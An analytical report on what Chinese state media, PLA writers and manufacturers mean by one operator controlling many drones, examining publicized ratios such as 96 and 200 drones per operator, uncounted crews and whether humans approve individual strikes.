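# One operator, many drones: operator-to-swarm ratios in Chinese military writing

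## What does it mean for one person to control many drones?

Chinese military authors, engineers and state broadcasters describe a single person directing a group of dozens or hundreds of drones, which they call "one-controls-many" (一控多). The operator-to-drone ratio is the number of drones that one operator directs. Most military drones still have one or more people to each aircraft, so even ten drones to one operator would be a large change for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

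The publicized ratios are far higher than ten drones per operator. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV released details of a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. According to Asia Society (2026), CCTV said one soldier could control a swarm of more than 200 drones. NDTV, covering the same programme, reported that the drones could divide tasks among themselves using "autonomous algorithms".

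"Control" could mean very different things here. The soldier might be flying the aircraft, though nobody could fly 200 at once. The soldier might be giving the whole group a task, such as searching a valley, and leaving the drones to work out which of them goes where. Or the soldier might only be pressing a launch button, after which each aircraft carries out preloaded instructions. These kinds of control differ in how much the operator knows about any one drone and in whether the operator could stop a mistake.

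Manufacturers also use "control" loosely. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company, claims that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones. But in a 2026 state media video quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), the engineers claim that the drones "operate entirely on their own without human controls". Both claims can be true only if "control" means something much more limited than steering, such as choosing or starting the mission.

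### Piloted, scripted and coordinating drones

In remote piloting, a person steers the aircraft by radio. Lv, Ran and colleagues (2024), in *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle intelligent cooperation*, describe this as the main way drones are currently controlled. They write that operators sit at a ground station, and that some aircraft still need two or more of them to manage both the drone and its payload. For those aircraft, the ratio of drones to operators is below one. Lv and colleagues think this arrangement works poorly on a complex, fast-changing battlefield.

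A preprogrammed formation needs no pilot. According to the documentation for Skybrush, a system for running drone light shows, each drone flies its own stored path. During the show, nobody steers the drones by radio, and they do not communicate with one another. The operator keeps a link for taking over any or all of them, though with a large fleet, taking over all of them can hardly mean more than sending a common order, such as to land.

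Light shows produce enormous ratios, but they have almost no bearing on whether one person could manage drones in combat, because every movement is fixed before take-off. TechRadar's *China smashes drone display world record* describes a show of 15,947 drones, each on a programmed path, run from a single computer. In February 2026 a Chinese company raised the single-computer record to 22,580 in Hefei (DroneXL, 2026), more than a hundred times the soldier's 200. That record doesn't include how many people prepared and ran the show. The official vocabulary is also unreliable, since Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* lists a larger display, of 33,615 drones in May 2026, under "remote controlled", which most readers would take to mean piloted.

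A swarm (集群 or 蜂群) is a group of drones that share information and coordinate among themselves. *Drone Swarms* (2020) excludes light shows because their drones follow a script and do not respond to their surroundings. Li Xuelong and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an built a small swarm that uses what China Daily called a "group chat" for drones. Each drone reports what it sees and hears in ordinary human language, and the others adjust what they do. Wang Yingxun, director of the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics, similarly distinguishes swarm coordination algorithms from the "fixed script programs" of single drones, and considers the algorithms far more complex (cited in Ditter, *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, 2025).

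Control theory offers one exact sense in which a few commands can steer many machines. Lv and colleagues review their own group's work on "pinning" control, which they liken to leading an ox by the nose. They model a swarm of N members, in which each member's movement depends on its own dynamics and on the states of the neighbours it is linked to in the network. Only *l* of the N members, the pinned ones, receive an outside control input, and the rest follow through their links. How small *l* can be depends on the shape of the network, the strength of the links and how forcefully the controller corrects errors. If five pinned members were enough for a swarm of 200, commands to five aircraft would move all 200. The model describes only motion. It has no term for a target or a weapon, so steering 200 drones this way would not mean that the operator had examined anything they might attack.

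Some drones switch from human to software control in mid-flight. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* recounts that in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airbases, operators piloted the drones remotely, and onboard software took over if the signal lagged or failed. The article counts a mass launch as a swarm only if the drones fly without continuous human steering and can identify targets autonomously. That test seems too loose, because a hundred drones could pass it by each finding a target alone, without exchanging any messages. Coordinating with other drones and choosing targets are separate abilities, and a high ratio of drones to operators is not evidence of either.

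### What the ratio counts

The operator-to-drone ratio counts only the operator and leaves out everyone else needed to run the swarm. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes CETC's system as having launch vehicles that carry 48 drones each, a command vehicle that reportedly manages up to 96, and a support vehicle for logistics and maintenance. A full swarm of 96 therefore needs two launchers, one command vehicle and at least one support vehicle. With one person in each of these four vehicles, the system would fly 24 drones per person, a quarter of the advertised figure, and the real crews are probably larger. CCTV's comparison of the system to one person flying 100 kites on a single string omits the crews of the other vehicles.

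At such ratios, the operator exercises supervisory control, which means setting goals, watching progress and intervening, while the machines handle flight and coordination. *One-Control Many*, a Sandia National Laboratories page from an American programme with the same aim, assigns high-level perception, tactics and strategy to the person and automates the lower-level functions. According to the same page, most deployed unmanned systems require crews of several people, so in the United States too, control by a single operator has been more a goal than normal practice.

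Supervising drones in flight is a different job from approving their attacks. An engagement is one attack on one target by one or more drones. In individual review, a person examines and approves a particular engagement before the weapon strikes. In group authorization, one approval covers several engagements, a class of targets or an area.

Suppose one operator sends twelve drones against four radar sites, three drones to a site, for a total of four engagements. Under individual review, the operator looks at each site and approves four times. Under group authorization, the operator might approve once, for "the radars on this ridge", and the drones would strike all four sites without further approval. The ratio is twelve drones to one operator in both cases. Pressing a launch button can be a group authorization if the drones already carry their target list and nobody will review the targets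 again before they strike.

### In, on and outside the loop

Chinese authors sort the relation between person and drone into three categories that resemble the familiar English ones.

| Category | What the person and the drone do |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop (人在环中) | A person controls the drone remotely throughout. |
| Human on the loop (人在环上) | The drone follows preset instructions, and a person intervenes when necessary. |
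| Human outside the loop (人在环外) | The drone carries out combat tasks from its own reading of the commander's intent. |

The Chinese category "in the loop" resembles the English one but is narrower. English-language writers commonly use the phrase for any weapon that cannot strike until a person approves the attack, however much of the flying the machine does. The Chinese category requires remote control from start to finish. Suppose a drone flies itself to a search area, finds a vehicle, sends back a picture and waits for permission to fire. Many English-speaking readers would say that it has a human in the loop, but in the Chinese scheme it belongs nearer to "on the loop" because nobody has controlled it throughout.

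One person directing 200 drones cannot be "in the loop" in the Chinese sense. A Chinese author who describes a swarm as "on the loop" may therefore mean that the operator approves every strike, or that the operator watches a map and steps in only when something goes wrong. The term could be consistent with a rule requiring human intervention before a strike. Even a drone described as "outside the loop" acts on intent that a commander has formed.

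Usage varies among Chinese engineers as well. Lv and colleagues use a different Chinese word for "loop" (回路 instead of 环) when they write of a human "on the loop". In the design they describe for teams of crewed aircraft and drones, the pilot, the pilot's decision aids and the drones all have some autonomy, and a software layer adjusts the division of control authority during the mission. An outsider who knew such a system's category at take-off would not know from that who had control an hour later.

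### Who speaks, and with what authority

"Chinese military writing" ranges from strategy textbooks to company publicity. The government's defence white papers and the *Science of Military Strategy*, a book in which a leading PLA institution sets out its view of war for senior officers, carry the most authority. *China Military Science*, the journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, and *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, rank below them. Both carry signed articles, which may express only one officer's opinion. Technical journals come next, followed by state television and manufacturers. None of these sources is a binding regulation for units in the field, and the PLA does not publish most of its operational regulations.

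The lower tiers overlap with the arms industry. Ditter, an analyst at the American research organization CNA, drew on PLA professional journals, the defence industry's technical journals and media under PLA or party control. Manufacturers sponsor several of the journals. The arms maker NORINCO, for example, sponsors the popular magazine *Weapon*. The review by Lv and colleagues appeared in an academic journal, but two of its four authors work at a research institute of CETC, which builds the 96-drone system.

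In Ditter's survey, the tone varies widely between outlets. In 2020, researchers from the National University of Defense Technology wrote in its journal that Chinese research on drone swarms was still "in the theoretical research stage". In 2021, a shipbuilding journal published an assessment that earlier Chinese work had aimed mainly at "large-scale formations and control", while American researchers had moved on to combat missions. That same year, an industry website with PLA ties declared that only China and the United States had the technology to control "hundreds or thousands of drones in a swarm". Real progress may explain part of the difference, but a year is a short time to go from theoretical research to controlling hundreds or thousands of drones.

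In May 2021 CCTV reported a CETC test of a launcher for up to 200 drones. Senior Colonel Wang Mingliang, a professor at the Air Force Command College, told the broadcaster that it was a very important step toward a "true swarm", which implies that the PLA did not yet have one. The launcher's capacity doesn't show how many drones one person could direct once they are in the air. Wang's interview can still be informative, but his rank does not put it in a higher tier of evidence than other television interviews.

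The top tier offers much less detail. Saxena, in *China's Drone Ecosystem*, quotes the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* as saying that operations have become "increasingly inseparable from the support of intelligent unmanned systems". (Saxena credits the book to the Academy of Military Sciences, but the researchers Chen and Stewart cite the National Defense University Press as its publisher.) The quoted passage endorses the technology but does not specify who gives the orders, how many machines one person should direct or what the machines may decide alone.

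Chen and Stewart found in April 2025 that the most authoritative Chinese texts generally contain praise for unmanned warfare but almost nothing about autonomy and command. The PLA may not have settled these questions, or it may have settled them in documents that outsiders cannot read. Either way, a ratio announced by a broadcaster or manufacturer is weak evidence of what the PLA's leadership has decided about the operator's role.

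## What ratios have Chinese sources claimed, and what do units actually do?

In November 2017 CETC launched 200 drones as a swarm, according to the defence publisher Janes (2020). In January 2026 CCTV put the number of drones in a National University of Defense Technology test at "more than 200", according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). The number of aircraft had hardly grown in eight years, but Chinese sources had begun to give the number of operators too. CETC's early announcements were about how many drones flew together, whereas CCTV said in both of its 2026 broadcasts that a single person controlled them all.

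The table lists the main claims by date. Mönch's *Swarm Intelligence Key to Future Development* and China Daily's *China launches record-breaking drone swarm* (2017) cover the two earliest flights. The fullest English record of Atlas, CETC's 96-drone system, is *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the script and shot list that CCTV's footage service, CCTV+, supplied with the film. Some announcements give only a launcher's capacity, which may differ from the number of drones that flew.

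| Date and claimant | Reported by | Drones launched | Drones under one operator | Task shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016, CETC | Mönch | 67 | No figure | Flying together | A real attack |
| June 2017, CETC | China Daily | 119 | No figure | Catapult take-offs, formations | Search, targets, weapons |
| November 2017, CETC | Janes | 200 | No figure | Mass launch | A combat task |
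| 2020, CETC | Ditter | Launcher holds 48 | No figure | Launch from a vehicle and a helicopter, formations, surveillance, strikes | How many people directed the drones |
| May 2021, CETC | Ditter | Launcher holds up to 200 | No figure | Test of the launcher | One person directing 200 drones in flight |
| January 2026, National University of Defense Technology | Rediff | More than 200 | More than 200 | Division of roles, monitoring on a screen | A strike on a target, the size of the crew |
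| March 2026, CETC (Atlas) | CCTV+ | No figure; each launcher holds 48 | Up to 96 | Reconnaissance, identification, a strike on one target | Approval of the strike, the size of the crew |

### Record flights and launchers, 2016 to 2021

CETC set the first of these records at the airshow in Zhuhai, China's main aerospace exhibition. Its swarm of 67 drones was larger than a US Navy swarm of 50, according to Mönch. At the same show CETC and Tsinghua University released a video of a swarm flying in patterns that the drones' own network generated. The drones were unarmed, according to Popular Science's *China is making 1,000-UAV drone swarms now*. The video also included a computer-animated attack in which drones hunted a missile launcher through a city and dived into it.

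In *Drone swarms vs conventional arms*, Feng (2017) described the aircraft in the June 2017 flight as little larger than model planes. Huge rubber bands launched them one at a time, and they then flew in formation over some mountains. Popular Science gives their number as 117, not 119. Launching that many aircraft this way must have taken several people, and the published figure leaves them out.

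Yicai Global carried CETC's announcement of the 200-drone record on May 16, most likely in 2018 if Janes has the right date for the trial. Citing the state news agency Xinhua, it mentioned scouting and emergency communications as uses.

By 2020 CETC was testing drone swarms for attack. Ditter cites a report from the drone research institute of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics that called a CETC trial the "first practical test" of fixed-wing swarms for ground surveillance and precision strike. One set of drones took off from a vehicle that could launch 48 at a time, and a helicopter released another set. The drones formed up, changed formation, watched the ground and carried out strikes.

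Janes noticed in that year's footage that the drones were sending imagery back to the operator. The operator could therefore look at a target before a strike, which would be impossible with only a map of drone positions. But the imagery link doesn't establish that the operator had to look, or that the drones would have waited.

Janes also cited the Chinese magazine *Ordnance Technology*, which reported in October 2020 that the successful trials would probably bring the vehicle-borne system into PLA service soon. Seven months later, CCTV reported another CETC test, this time of the 200-drone launcher.

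### The January 2026 test

On January 20, 2026, CCTV broadcast its report on the university's test. According to Rediff's account, which draws on CCTV and the *South China Morning Post*, several vehicles launched fixed-wing drones at the same time. The drones then divided the work, with some scouting, some jamming or acting as decoys, and others assigned to attack. Each could switch between roles. The university had trained the swarm in simulators and real flights.

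Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at the university, told CCTV that every drone carries its own algorithm and that the drones work together through "autonomous negotiation". If that is accurate, the operator doesn't assign roles to the drones one by one.

The launch vehicle was the Swarm I. It carries 48 drones, according to a Tom's Hardware story that 3DTested also published as *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm*. Four full vehicles would hold 192 drones, so a swarm of "more than 200" would need at least five. The reports don't give the crew size for any of the vehicles.

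The evidence that one soldier ran the swarm is weaker than the headlines suggest. The *South China Morning Post* quoted CCTV as saying that "even a single person can control" the swarm. This describes what the system allows, and it would be true even if three people had shared the work that day. Rediff's account of the footage describes more than one researcher watching the live status of multiple drones on a screen. Even a flawless run by one researcher would be weak evidence about soldiers, because people who helped build a system can presumably run it better than a soldier with a few weeks of training.

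Xiang told CCTV that his team had tested an anti-jamming algorithm amid electromagnetic interference, and that drones carrying it could plan their own flight paths and continue searching an area as a swarm. He was describing a search, so his claim is narrower than the Tom's Hardware headline, which has the drones cooperating "even after losing communication with operator". The reports don't establish whether a drone with an attack role would strike, wait or fly home after losing its link, which is the most important question for human control.

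Lost links also complicate the ratio. If jamming cut an operator's links to 150 of 200 drones, all 200 might keep working, and a broadcaster could still call them one person's swarm, but the operator would be directing 50 at most.

The accounts of this broadcast describe neither a strike nor a human approving one. They present attack as a role the drones can take on, but mention no target, hit or miss. DroneXL judged that the test "almost certainly" took place in clear skies over terrain mapped in advance, with nobody shooting back. CCTV didn't publish the conditions, so this is an inference, though a reasonable one about a first public showing.

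### Atlas and the strike of March 2026

CCTV released the Atlas film on March 25, 2026, as the system's first "full-process" demonstration, from reconnaissance to strike. Atlas's launch vehicle, the Swarm-2, debuted at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024. The crew can choose which types of fixed-wing drone to launch and in what order. For instance, they can launch reconnaissance drones first to find the enemy, or jammers ahead of the attack drones.

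For the test, CETC set up three targets that looked alike, and the system had to find and hit the one representing a command vehicle. In the film, an engineer, Zhang Wei, announces that the swarm has "autonomously identified" it and says, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." The film then shows the view from a drone as it closes on the target and hits it.

One run with three candidates is weak evidence that the drones can tell targets apart, because a drone choosing at random would have picked the right vehicle one time in three. CCTV+ doesn't report the number of attempts, the distance, or what distinguished the command vehicle from the other two. SlashGear notes that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and state-affiliated experts.

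The accounts also disagree about the order of events. In the CCTV+ script, the system identifies the command vehicle and then opens the launcher. The order is the same in Huanqiu's *首次全流程展示!国产无人机蜂群作战系统震撼亮相* (2026), a Chinese text from CCTV's military channel. But in EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026), the drones launch first and then locate the target. Both could be partly right if reconnaissance drones went up first and attack drones followed. The order matters because, if the attack drones were still in their tubes when the system picked its target, the operator had a natural pause in which to check the choice and refuse to launch. Otherwise, the operator would have had to check it while the drones were approaching.

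Neither the CCTV+ shot list nor the script mentions a request for permission, a confirmation or an order to fire, but this doesn't prove that the drones struck without approval. The shot list includes the operator of the system "working", between shots of the launch and shots of the screens. Zhang's "we will carry out" might refer to a decision someone had just made, or he might have been telling viewers what came next. The international version of the film lasts 79 seconds, and an editor could easily have cut a button press. "Autonomous strike" could also mean that the drone guided itself to a target that a person had accepted.

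Even if an approval had been visible, it would have revealed little about the ratio, because the test involved a single engagement. One person can review one target whether the swarm has four drones or 96. Reviewing many targets at once is harder, and CETC did not test that.

CCTV+ also does not give the number of drones that took part. The figure of 96 appears in a general description of what the system can do, which also mentions "nearly 100" drones flying in dense formation and avoiding collisions. The shot list includes drones in flight, a screen showing the swarm and an animation of it.

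A Swarm-2 releases one drone every three seconds so that each has room to fly. A launcher holding 48 drones therefore takes 47 intervals, or 141 seconds, to empty. Two launchers firing at the same time would put all 96 drones in the air in 141 seconds, while launching them in a single stream would take 285 seconds. Drones that reports describe as "simultaneously" launched may have been released one after another at short intervals like these.

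A longer Chinese account, Huanqiu's *大规模、全自主!我国无人机蜂群战力硬核盘点*, has "fully autonomous" in its title and adds Zhang's explanation of how the swarm divides up. One group was sealing off an area, a second was searching and circling to track, and a third was flying in a ring as the reserve, ready to replace drones that the enemy destroyed or to fill gaps when the tasks changed. The account also describes a single technician (技术人员) "easily" controlling 96 drones in air combat missions. The word "technician" may well refer to an employee of the manufacturer.

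### Ninety-six drones per what?

According to CCTV's text, one person controls the 96 drones. In the version that EurAsian Times took from the *Global Times*, a party-run newspaper, one command vehicle controls them. These ratios would be the same only if the vehicle had one operator. If three people separately monitored the map, video and radio links, no one person would be controlling all 96 drones.

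The two launchers and the support vehicle also need crews, but no published source gives the crew size of any Atlas vehicle. One person in each vehicle, as in the earlier example, would mean 24 drones per person. Two in each would mean 12, and three would mean 8. Once the crew sizes are known, ratios like these can be used to estimate how many soldiers the PLA would need for a given number of drones. The figure of 96 is relevant instead to the load on the person at the screen.

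The January ratio also falls when vehicle crews are counted. If the university's swarm used five launchers plus a command vehicle and a support vehicle, as Atlas does, one person per vehicle would mean seven people for a little over 200 drones, or about 29 drones each. That would be only slightly better than Atlas, although the headline figure is more than twice as high. Adding launchers puts more drones under one operator, but it also requires more drivers and loaders.

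Driverless launchers could change this. Legal Daily's *采用新能源动力、可联网智能作战，细看航展“无人军团* (December 2, 2026) describes vehicles that the organizers of the coming Zhuhai airshow had previewed for export. One is a tracked robot with two banks of launch tubes and a machine gun for self-defence. It carries several dozen light loitering munitions, small drones that circle until they find a target to dive into. According to the exhibitors, it can fire them in quick succession like a rocket launcher, and the munitions search for and attack targets by themselves at ranges of ten-odd kilometres. If robots like this replaced both Atlas launchers, and the two remaining vehicles had one person each, there would be 48 drones per person.

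But a vehicle without a driver may still have a person steering it remotely. Another robot in the same preview, a small eight-wheeled carrier for quadcopter-type drones, has five antennas. An observer told the reporter that these might be for steering the vehicle remotely, managing the drones' take-off and landing, and sending back data. If so, removing the crew would move some of their work to a remote operator.

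The drone count in the ratio is equally ambiguous. Of the 96 drones, some scout, some jam and some wait in reserve. Only those carrying warheads or assigned an electronic attack can carry out an engagement. The published ratio would be 96 to one whether 60 of the drones were armed or 20, and whether those were heading for twenty targets or one.

### What soldiers were doing in 2026

As of 2025, there was no public evidence that any of these swarm prototypes was fully operational with ordinary combat units. Reports from 2026 describe drones in army training at length, but they don't identify any unit with Atlas or the Swarm I.

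People's Daily Online's *无人机“发烧友”走上战场前沿* (2026), a June report originally from the PLA's own news site, describes a brigade of the 83rd Group Army using drones to check its camouflage. After one team had hidden its positions, Sergeant Liu Xiaoliang and a few comrades watched screens and used joysticks to fly several drones low over the site from different angles, looking for flaws. This manual control is "in the loop" in the strict Chinese sense. The report doesn't specify how many drones each soldier flew, but several soldiers with joysticks and several drones suggest a ratio near one to one.

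DroneXL mentions 2024 footage of PLA units training with first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Each of these drones also normally needs its own pilot.

In August 2026 the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* used the word "swarm" in the headline of a video about an army exercise in northern China (Liu and Zhang 2026, *指导员研出新战法，无人机蜂群+装甲车，地空协同砺精兵*). In its account, several drones carrying breaching charges dived on the enemy's obstacles on the commander's order. A group of smoke-laying drones then blinded the observation posts and firing points, and soldiers advanced behind the smoke. This is a plausible way for an ordinary combined-arms brigade to use many drones, and the attack at least followed a human order. But the account does not give the number of drones or operators, or indicate that the drones exchanged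 information. Ten pilots could each have flown one drone on the same order. The item was also publicity for the officer in charge, a political instructor who had just won a national award, so the reporters had little reason to explain how the drones worked.

The PLA has also trained against swarms. Kadidal, Pandey and Pardhi, in *Chinese drill against UAV swarm yields limited success*, examined CCTV footage of an air-defence exercise in which the attacking "swarm" consisted of at least 11 or 12 commercial-type drones. Destroying even that many took both guns and missiles. The organizers may have kept the number small to limit cost or risk, so the drill doesn't show how large a swarm the PLA could launch. It does show that "swarm" in training can mean about a dozen aircraft, while the publicized ratios run to 96 and 200.

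These reports show only a few scenes that official media chose to publish, and the PLA may have swarm units that it does not show. Secrecy can't fully explain the gap, though, because the same media have broadcast the prototypes. A line brigade using Atlas well would make better publicity than a technician at a test range. *Ordnance Technology*'s forecast of service "shortly" was also almost six years old by then.

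### Hongshan and the airshow of December 2026

Some of the newest Chinese systems come without an operator ratio. One is Hongshan, a mission management system that plans and directs the work of many unmanned machines. It was developed by Aerospace Times Feihong, part of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. The company used it to demonstrate coordinated swarm flights at Airshow China in 2024. An upgraded version is due to appear at the next show, from December 7 to 13, 2026, according to Liang (2026), *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*.

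The upgrade is meant to connect drones, ground vehicles and boats from different manufacturers. It would take in reconnaissance, simulate the battle, generate strike plans with AI and assess the results. A person supervising such a system might never deal with single drones or even single swarms. They could instead be approving a plan that covers many engagements, which would make the approval a group authorization. Liang's article does not describe this approval step. The company lists "traceability" among the system's strengths, which might mean a record of who ordered what, or only logs for the engineers.

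For the show, Feihong plans to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia about 2,600 kilometres away. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the *Global Times* that the machines at the far end must be able to decide for themselves to make up for satellite delay. His argument is much stronger for flying than for approving strikes. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, some 36,000 kilometres up, takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, which is too long for a pilot trying to steer around a tree but would hardly affect someone deciding whether a vehicle is a legitimate target.

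If the demonstration goes as planned, it will provide evidence about range and connecting different machines. It will not show how many people sit in the command centre unless the company publishes that number.

### CETC's own warning

On September 6, 2026, CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute published an assessment of the state of Chinese swarms. Zhang Wei, the engineer in the Atlas film, appears to work for this institute. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reported the next day that the institute considers China to be moving from "isolated experiments and small-scale demonstrations" to systematic deployment. By this account, deployment was at best under way five and a half months after the Atlas broadcast.

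The institute proposed judging a swarm by five abilities: surviving, understanding its surroundings, planning, carrying out missions and learning. The list does not include the number of drones per operator. The institute claimed significant progress in all five abilities. It said that swarms of identical drones can already recover from losses, jamming and broken communications, and that China has "fully mastered" the coordination of large fixed-wing swarms, including how they change formation and allocate tasks.

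Its list of remaining problems is more informative, because a manufacturer gains little by inventing weaknesses. Drones still have trouble recognizing small targets against a cluttered background, which is harder than picking one of three targets on a test range. Tactics against an enemy who adapts are still being explored. Swarms that combine different kinds of machine will become practical only after further breakthroughs in algorithms and networking. In March, CCTV had presented Atlas's range of large and small drones as an existing strength. The two statements are compatible if CETC's engineers count drones of several sizes as one kind, but the broadcast gave viewers no indication that mixing was a problem.

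The institute also criticized its own industry for overlapping projects, duplicated development and too much attention to hype. It wanted common standards, frequent demonstrations and realistic drills to bring the technology closer to combat readiness. Self-interest may have played a part, since CETC, a large state company, would benefit from common standards and fewer rivals. But CETC had itself publicized record flights of 67, 119 and 200 drones, and its institute now warned that people are too easily impressed by the sight of "hundreds of drones flying together", which does not prove that a swarm can fight.

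## Why do Chinese military writers want fewer operators?

Chinese military writers mostly argue for having more drones, and their wish for fewer operators follows from that. They expect large numbers to overwhelm air defences, to cost less than advanced weapons and to spare soldiers' lives. But if every drone needs its own pilot, an attack by hundreds of drones needs hundreds of pilots at the same time.

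### A pilot for every drone

First-person-view (FPV) drones are the usual example. Song Bo of China National Radio, in *一人操控一支军队？* (2026), calls one-to-one control of these drones a waste of manpower because a person has to fly each one the whole way. This leaves a unit limited by how many people it has. Song doesn't say how many pilots any army lacks.

If each of Atlas's 96 drones had its own pilot, keeping them all in the air around the clock in three eight-hour shifts would take 288 pilots, compared with three if one operator per shift controlled them all. The PLA has about two million people in uniform and could easily find 288 pilots, but 10,000 drones would need 30,000.

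The saving is this large only if all the drones have to fly at the same time. Otherwise, twelve pilots could fly the same 96 drones in eight waves, finishing in four hours if each flight took half an hour including preparation. That may be good enough for wearing down a trench line over an afternoon, in which case one-controls-many would save 11 pilots instead of 95.

A high ratio also doesn't remove the support crews that the published figures leave out, or the people who gather intelligence and check targets. Suppose these jobs take 40 people for a force of 96 drones. The unit needs 136 people with one pilot per drone, and 41 with a single operator. The number of pilots falls by 99 percent, but the total falls by only 70 percent. Some of the support work could also grow. In *无人化作战中的“小大”之辩* (*PLA Daily*, 2026), Li Zuohu and Wang Kui want small swarms to assign their own tasks and achieve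 the most with the fewest resources. But they also call for detailed intelligence on the enemy's weak points and a command system that fits each small strike into the overall plan, both of which need staff.

The manpower argument is most convincing for crews who already have another job. An article in *PLA Daily* (2023) says that in teams of crewed and unmanned vehicles, the drones should keep formation, avoid threats and carry out the crew's orders with fairly little help. It says existing machines are not autonomous enough for this, and that complete dependence on the crew is a problem in fast, complicated combat. A two-seat fighter has no room for extra drone pilots, so its crew would have to handle any flying the drones can't do themselves while also operating their own aircraft.

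Chinese experts also see drones as easier to train people on, according to Ditter. He cites a 2023 article in *Defense Science and Technology Industry*, the publication of China's defence industry regulator, which said that drones in Ukraine needed little or no operator training. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that operators are scarce. If almost anyone can learn to fly a drone quickly, an army can train more pilots and has less need for each one to control many drones. A person supervising 96 drones may also need more training than an FPV pilot, because they have to understand the whole mission and recognize when the software is making a mistake.

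### Shao Yongling on an American test

Song's article was about a test in the United States in which one operator used three attack drones to strike three different targets. Shao Yongling, a Chinese military commentator, told Song that AI had played an important part in the test. In Shao's view, AI allows drones to avoid obstacles and make decisions, however many of them one person controls, and without it they can hardly carry out complex missions away from the operator.

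On this account, the ratio depends on how much the drones can do themselves. If each drone needs a person's attention for the whole flight, one person can manage only one drone. If each needs attention for a tenth of the flight, and the demands never overlap, one person could in principle manage ten. Better software increases how many drones one person can manage by reducing what the operator does for each drone.

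Shao expects this to let drones mass quickly, divide the work and attack in large waves. Small units could then have an advantage out of proportion to their size, and might even take on conventional armoured forces. Shao identifies two bottlenecks. One operator must be able to control far more than three drones, and the links must survive enemy jamming and interference among the swarm's own signals.

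Shao concludes that the test proved such swarm tactics technically possible, but this seems to overstate the result. Going from three drones to 96 is a 32-fold increase, and an operator with three targets can still look at each one. Three drones also produce little of the radio interference that Shao worries about.

### Speed and massed attack

Chinese writers often argue that people have become too slow for modern combat. *PLA Daily* (2021) reported that the time forces took to observe, orient themselves, decide and act fell from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, drones found and struck targets in almost real time. The article concludes that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look slow.

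These figures are poor evidence for reducing the number of operators. Ground crews flew Azerbaijan's armed drones remotely, so the fastest case in the series still had people at the controls. The time saving came largely from putting the camera and the weapon on the same aircraft.

Zhou Lixing, Guo Zhi and Li Bo make a better argument in *无人机作战技术加速演进* (2026), also in *PLA Daily*. They write that several hundred drones can divide up a complex task in an instant, some jamming, some acting as decoys and others breaking through, and that this is faster than human command. Coordination becomes harder as pilots are added, because 96 pilots form 4,560 pairs. A real unit would use team leaders instead of having everybody talk to everybody, but passing orders through them takes time.

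Coordination matters because the drones are supposed to arrive together. An air-defence system can engage only so many targets at once, and Zhou and his co-authors expect hundreds of drones from different heights and directions to use up that capacity. If a defence can shoot down 40 drones in the few minutes an attack lasts, 56 out of 96 drones arriving at once would get through. But the defence could shoot down all 96 if they came in four groups of 24, with time to reload between groups. Twelve pilots flying in waves would therefore fail, while 96 pilots, or one operator with a working swarm, might succeed.

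Saturation doesn't always require a swarm, because drones preprogrammed with fixed coordinates can also arrive together. Coordination in flight is useful mainly when the targets move or the attackers have to adjust to losses.

Delays further up the chain of command could also cancel the gain, for example if a swarm divides its tasks in one second but the operator then waits ten minutes for permission. According to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), writers in *PLA Daily* consider drone warfare too fast for China's chain of command. They point to Delta, the software that gives Ukrainian units a shared digital picture of the battlefield. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves.

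### Victory through quantity

The most direct case for large numbers of drones appeared in a *PLA Daily* article on March 17, 2026. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026), an analysis for the US Army War College, reports that the article proposes large-scale swarms as a possible way to win by quantity. The article cites Lanchester's square law, a mathematical model of attrition from the First World War.

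In the model, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units shooting at it. If side A has *A* units of effectiveness *a*, and side B has *B* units of effectiveness *b*, then:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

The difference *aA*² − *bB*² therefore stays constant during the fight, so the side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers wins. A force of 48 needs units four times as effective to match a force of 96.

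The same formula shows why the ratio would matter to a force short of operators. If *P* operators each direct *r* drones, the force has *Pr* drones and a strength of *aP*²*r*². In theory, doubling the number of drones per operator quadruples the strength without adding operators, as long as each drone remains as effective as before.

The law fits attack drones badly, though, because it assumes that every unit can keep shooting until the enemy destroys it, whereas a one-way drone destroys itself on its first hit. If each drone can hit one target, 96 drones can hit at most twice as many targets as 48. Saturation is a better reason to value numbers. If a defence can stop 40 drones, eight get through in an attack by 48 and 56 in an attack by 96, seven times as many. That advantage disappears if the defender buys enough cheap interceptors or uses a weapon that disables many drones at once.

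According to McCauley, the authors think cheap, mass-produced machines could replace the older practice of pursuing peak performance at ever higher cost. This depends on controlling costs, producing in volume and keeping units supplied, so some of the effort saved on pilots would move to factories and logistics. They add that drones do not tire or suffer mental stress in prolonged combat. The operator still does, and when one person controls the whole swarm, that person's fatigue affects every drone.

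The authors also acknowledge that combat effectiveness depends on morale, command and training, which are hard to quantify. They insist that people remain critical for strategic judgment, planning objectives and responding to sudden developments. McCauley finds that other PLA writers on AI-driven warfare insist on this too, and thinks it raises doubts about how much autonomy the PLA will allow. He adds that reliance on human control could reduce the impact of autonomous systems.

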